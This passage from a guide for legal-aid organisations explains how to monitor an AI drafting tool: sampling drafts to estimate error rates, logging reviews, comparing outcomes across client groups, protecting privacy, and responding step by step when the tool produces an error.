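A second person should also check a random sample of the drafts that reviewers approved. If she checks 300 and finds no serious error, the organisation can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding no serious error in 300 drafts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. In this illustrative year of 2,000 drafts, as many as 20 could still contain a serious error.

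That limit holds only if the second checker misses nothing. If she catches only 75% of serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%, or 27 drafts. At an hour each, the checks would take 300 hours a year, or about six a week. An organisation that can't spare the time could check fewer drafts, but finding no errors would then be weaker evidence that the rate is low.

### Review times and results by client group

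The organisation should record who reviewed each draft, how they reviewed it, what was wrong, and when it was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar log for the research that AI companies automate, with separate entries for defects found during review, after review, and after release. Defects found after release matter most to a legal-aid client, but a rise in their number may only mean that the organisation has started checking more thoroughly.

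Review time is useful mainly at the extremes. If a lawyer approves a draft with four authorities two minutes after opening it, she probably didn't read all four. The average is harder to interpret because it falls when drafts improve or reviewers skim, and rises when drafts get worse or the office takes on harder cases. A fall in review time is reassuring only if reviewers catch as many planted errors as before.

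The organisation should compare results between groups of clients, because an overall rate can look acceptable while one group does badly. If serious errors appear in 2% of drafts for 1,800 English-speaking clients and 10% of drafts for 200 Spanish-speaking clients, the overall rate is only 2.8%. A gap like this could be due to chance if the groups are smaller, or one group could have harder cases. These figures leave out people who hang up on the Spanish phone line, so the organisation should also count abandoned calls.

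These comparisons require personal information, which creates a privacy risk. The eviction-notice team found halfway through its project that its tool was storing tenants' names, addresses and incomes, and removed fields it did not need. The organisation can reduce the risk by keeping information such as language and disability in its case-management system and matching it to the drafts by case number, so that the vendor never receives it.

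### What happens to the people seeking help

None of these measures shows whether clients got what they were entitled to. Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system and found public evaluations of only seven. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. The evaluations mostly measured efficiency and staff experience, often by asking staff how much time they had saved. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people whose cases an AI tool had helped to sort, advise on or decide in a UK justice setting.

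Clients waiting for help may never benefit from the time a tool saves. In an evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade, staff reported saving time, but there was no evidence of higher productivity across the department. Sargeant also cites research in social care, where managers raised caseloads after a transcription tool saved time. A legal-aid organisation might do the same to help more people, but it should check whether each client still gets enough attention.

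A randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice, may provide better evidence. King's College London and several partners are running the trial and expect results in spring 2027.

A legal-aid organisation already knows whether it filed each appeal on time and often learns what the tribunal decided, so it can start monitoring the tool with that information. It could also phone 100 former clients a year to ask whether the benefit arrived and whether they understood the advice. It should call some of the people it refused to help as well, because they are the least likely to appear in its records.

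Case outcomes can mislead too. An organisation can raise its success rate by turning away difficult cases, and a change in the law or a new referee can change the rate even if the drafts stay the same. Results also arrive months after the work. The most useful comparison is between similar cases that staff handled with and without the tool over the same period, counting everyone who asked for help.

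### When the office finds an error

Suppose, as before, that an update stops the tool from reading photographs. Three weeks later, a paralegal notices that the worker's hearing argument, which the organisation has already sent, doesn't mention her doctor's note. The organisation should respond in this order, unless a deadline falls the same day, in which case it should deal with that first:

1. Stop the affected use. Staff stop giving the tool photographs, but they can keep using it for typed documents if a quick test shows that those still work.
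2. Find similar claims. Someone lists every file with a photograph since the update, including files whose drafts looked fine, and starts with those that have the nearest deadlines.
3. Protect the deadlines. Staff file short notices of appeal by hand, ask for hearings to be postponed, or request permission to add evidence. They can finish investigating the cause later.
4. Tell the client. The supervising lawyer explains what went wrong, what it could cost her and what the organisation is doing about it. She also tells the worker that she can get advice from another lawyer, because the organisation now has an interest in playing down its mistake.
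5. Correct the record. The lawyer sends the tribunal the note and a corrected argument. If the error is a false citation, she says plainly that the authority doesn't exist, since quietly replacing it would leave the tribunal misled.
6. Notify the insurer and the builder. The insurer needs to know about anything that could lead to a claim, and the vendor needs enough detail to reproduce the fault and warn its other customers.
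7. Change the process. The organisation adds the worker's file to its test set, with her permission and without her name, and starts using the feature again only after the tool passes.

Lawyers have a professional duty to tell the client about an error. In the United States, the ABA's Formal Opinion 481 of 2018 says that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error. In England and Wales, the SRA's code for solicitors, in force since 2019, requires them to be open with clients when things go wrong. Insurance policies may restrict what a lawyer can admit, so she should call the insurer the same day, but she shouldn't wait for a reply before informing the client.

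An organisation that learns of a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. UK law sets the same deadline.

Finding the cause of an error can take some work. The students who built the accommodation-letter chatbot noticed an inaccurate letter and eventually traced it to a safeguard that sometimes ended the interview too early. Correcting only the letter would have helped one tenant, but the next interview could have failed in the same way.

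### Who does what in the worker's case

A tool can also change without the organisation doing anything. Sargeant notes that companies often update their models with little notice, and that a newer model can do better on some tasks and worse on others. The organisation should rerun its test set after every update it hears about, and once a month to catch any it missed.

The Oklahoma team designed its tool so that lawyers can edit the legal rules in plain language. The tool logs who made each edit and on what authority, and automatically reruns the tests. An organisation that buys a tool can ask the vendor for the same features.

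The table assigns four failures in the worker's case. Where it says "the organisation", the office should write in a person's name.

| Failure | Who prevents it | Who detects it | Who answers for it | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | The supervising lawyer opens every authority before filing | A second lawyer who checks a sample, or the referee | The supervising lawyer, and the organisation if it gave her no time to check; the vendor if it broke a promise | The model's draft, the filed version, and a note of who opened each source and when |
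| Wrong deadline | The paralegal counts from the mailing date without the tool | A colleague who recounts it the same day | The supervising lawyer and the organisation | The dated refusal letter, both counts and the filing receipt |
| Leaked data | The organisation limits what staff upload, and the vendor secures it | The vendor, from its access logs, or a member of staff who sees an unusual upload | The organisation towards the worker; the vendor under its contract and any data-protection law that applies to it | The worker's signed notice, the contract, the upload log and the access logs |
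| Changed model | The vendor gives notice, and the organisation tests the new version before staff use it | The organisation, when it reruns the test set | The organisation for continuing to use it; the vendor if it broke a promise to give notice; the supervising lawyer for any draft she approved | The version number on each draft, the vendor's notices and dated test results |

The worker is not in any of the middle columns, although she bears the loss if everyone else fails. Her role is to confirm the facts, and the paralegal should also keep a note of the conversation in which she does so.

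A ticked box marked "reviewed" proves very little, because a reviewer can tick it without reading anything. A note that the lawyer opened a decision at 3:10 p.m. and removed it because it concerned a different statute is much stronger evidence of review. Detailed records can also hurt the organisation, for example by showing that it approved 40 arguments in a week when its lawyer had time to review 25. The vendor holds some of the most important records, including the access logs and version history, so the contract should require the vendor to provide them on request and keep them for as long as a client could still bring a claim.
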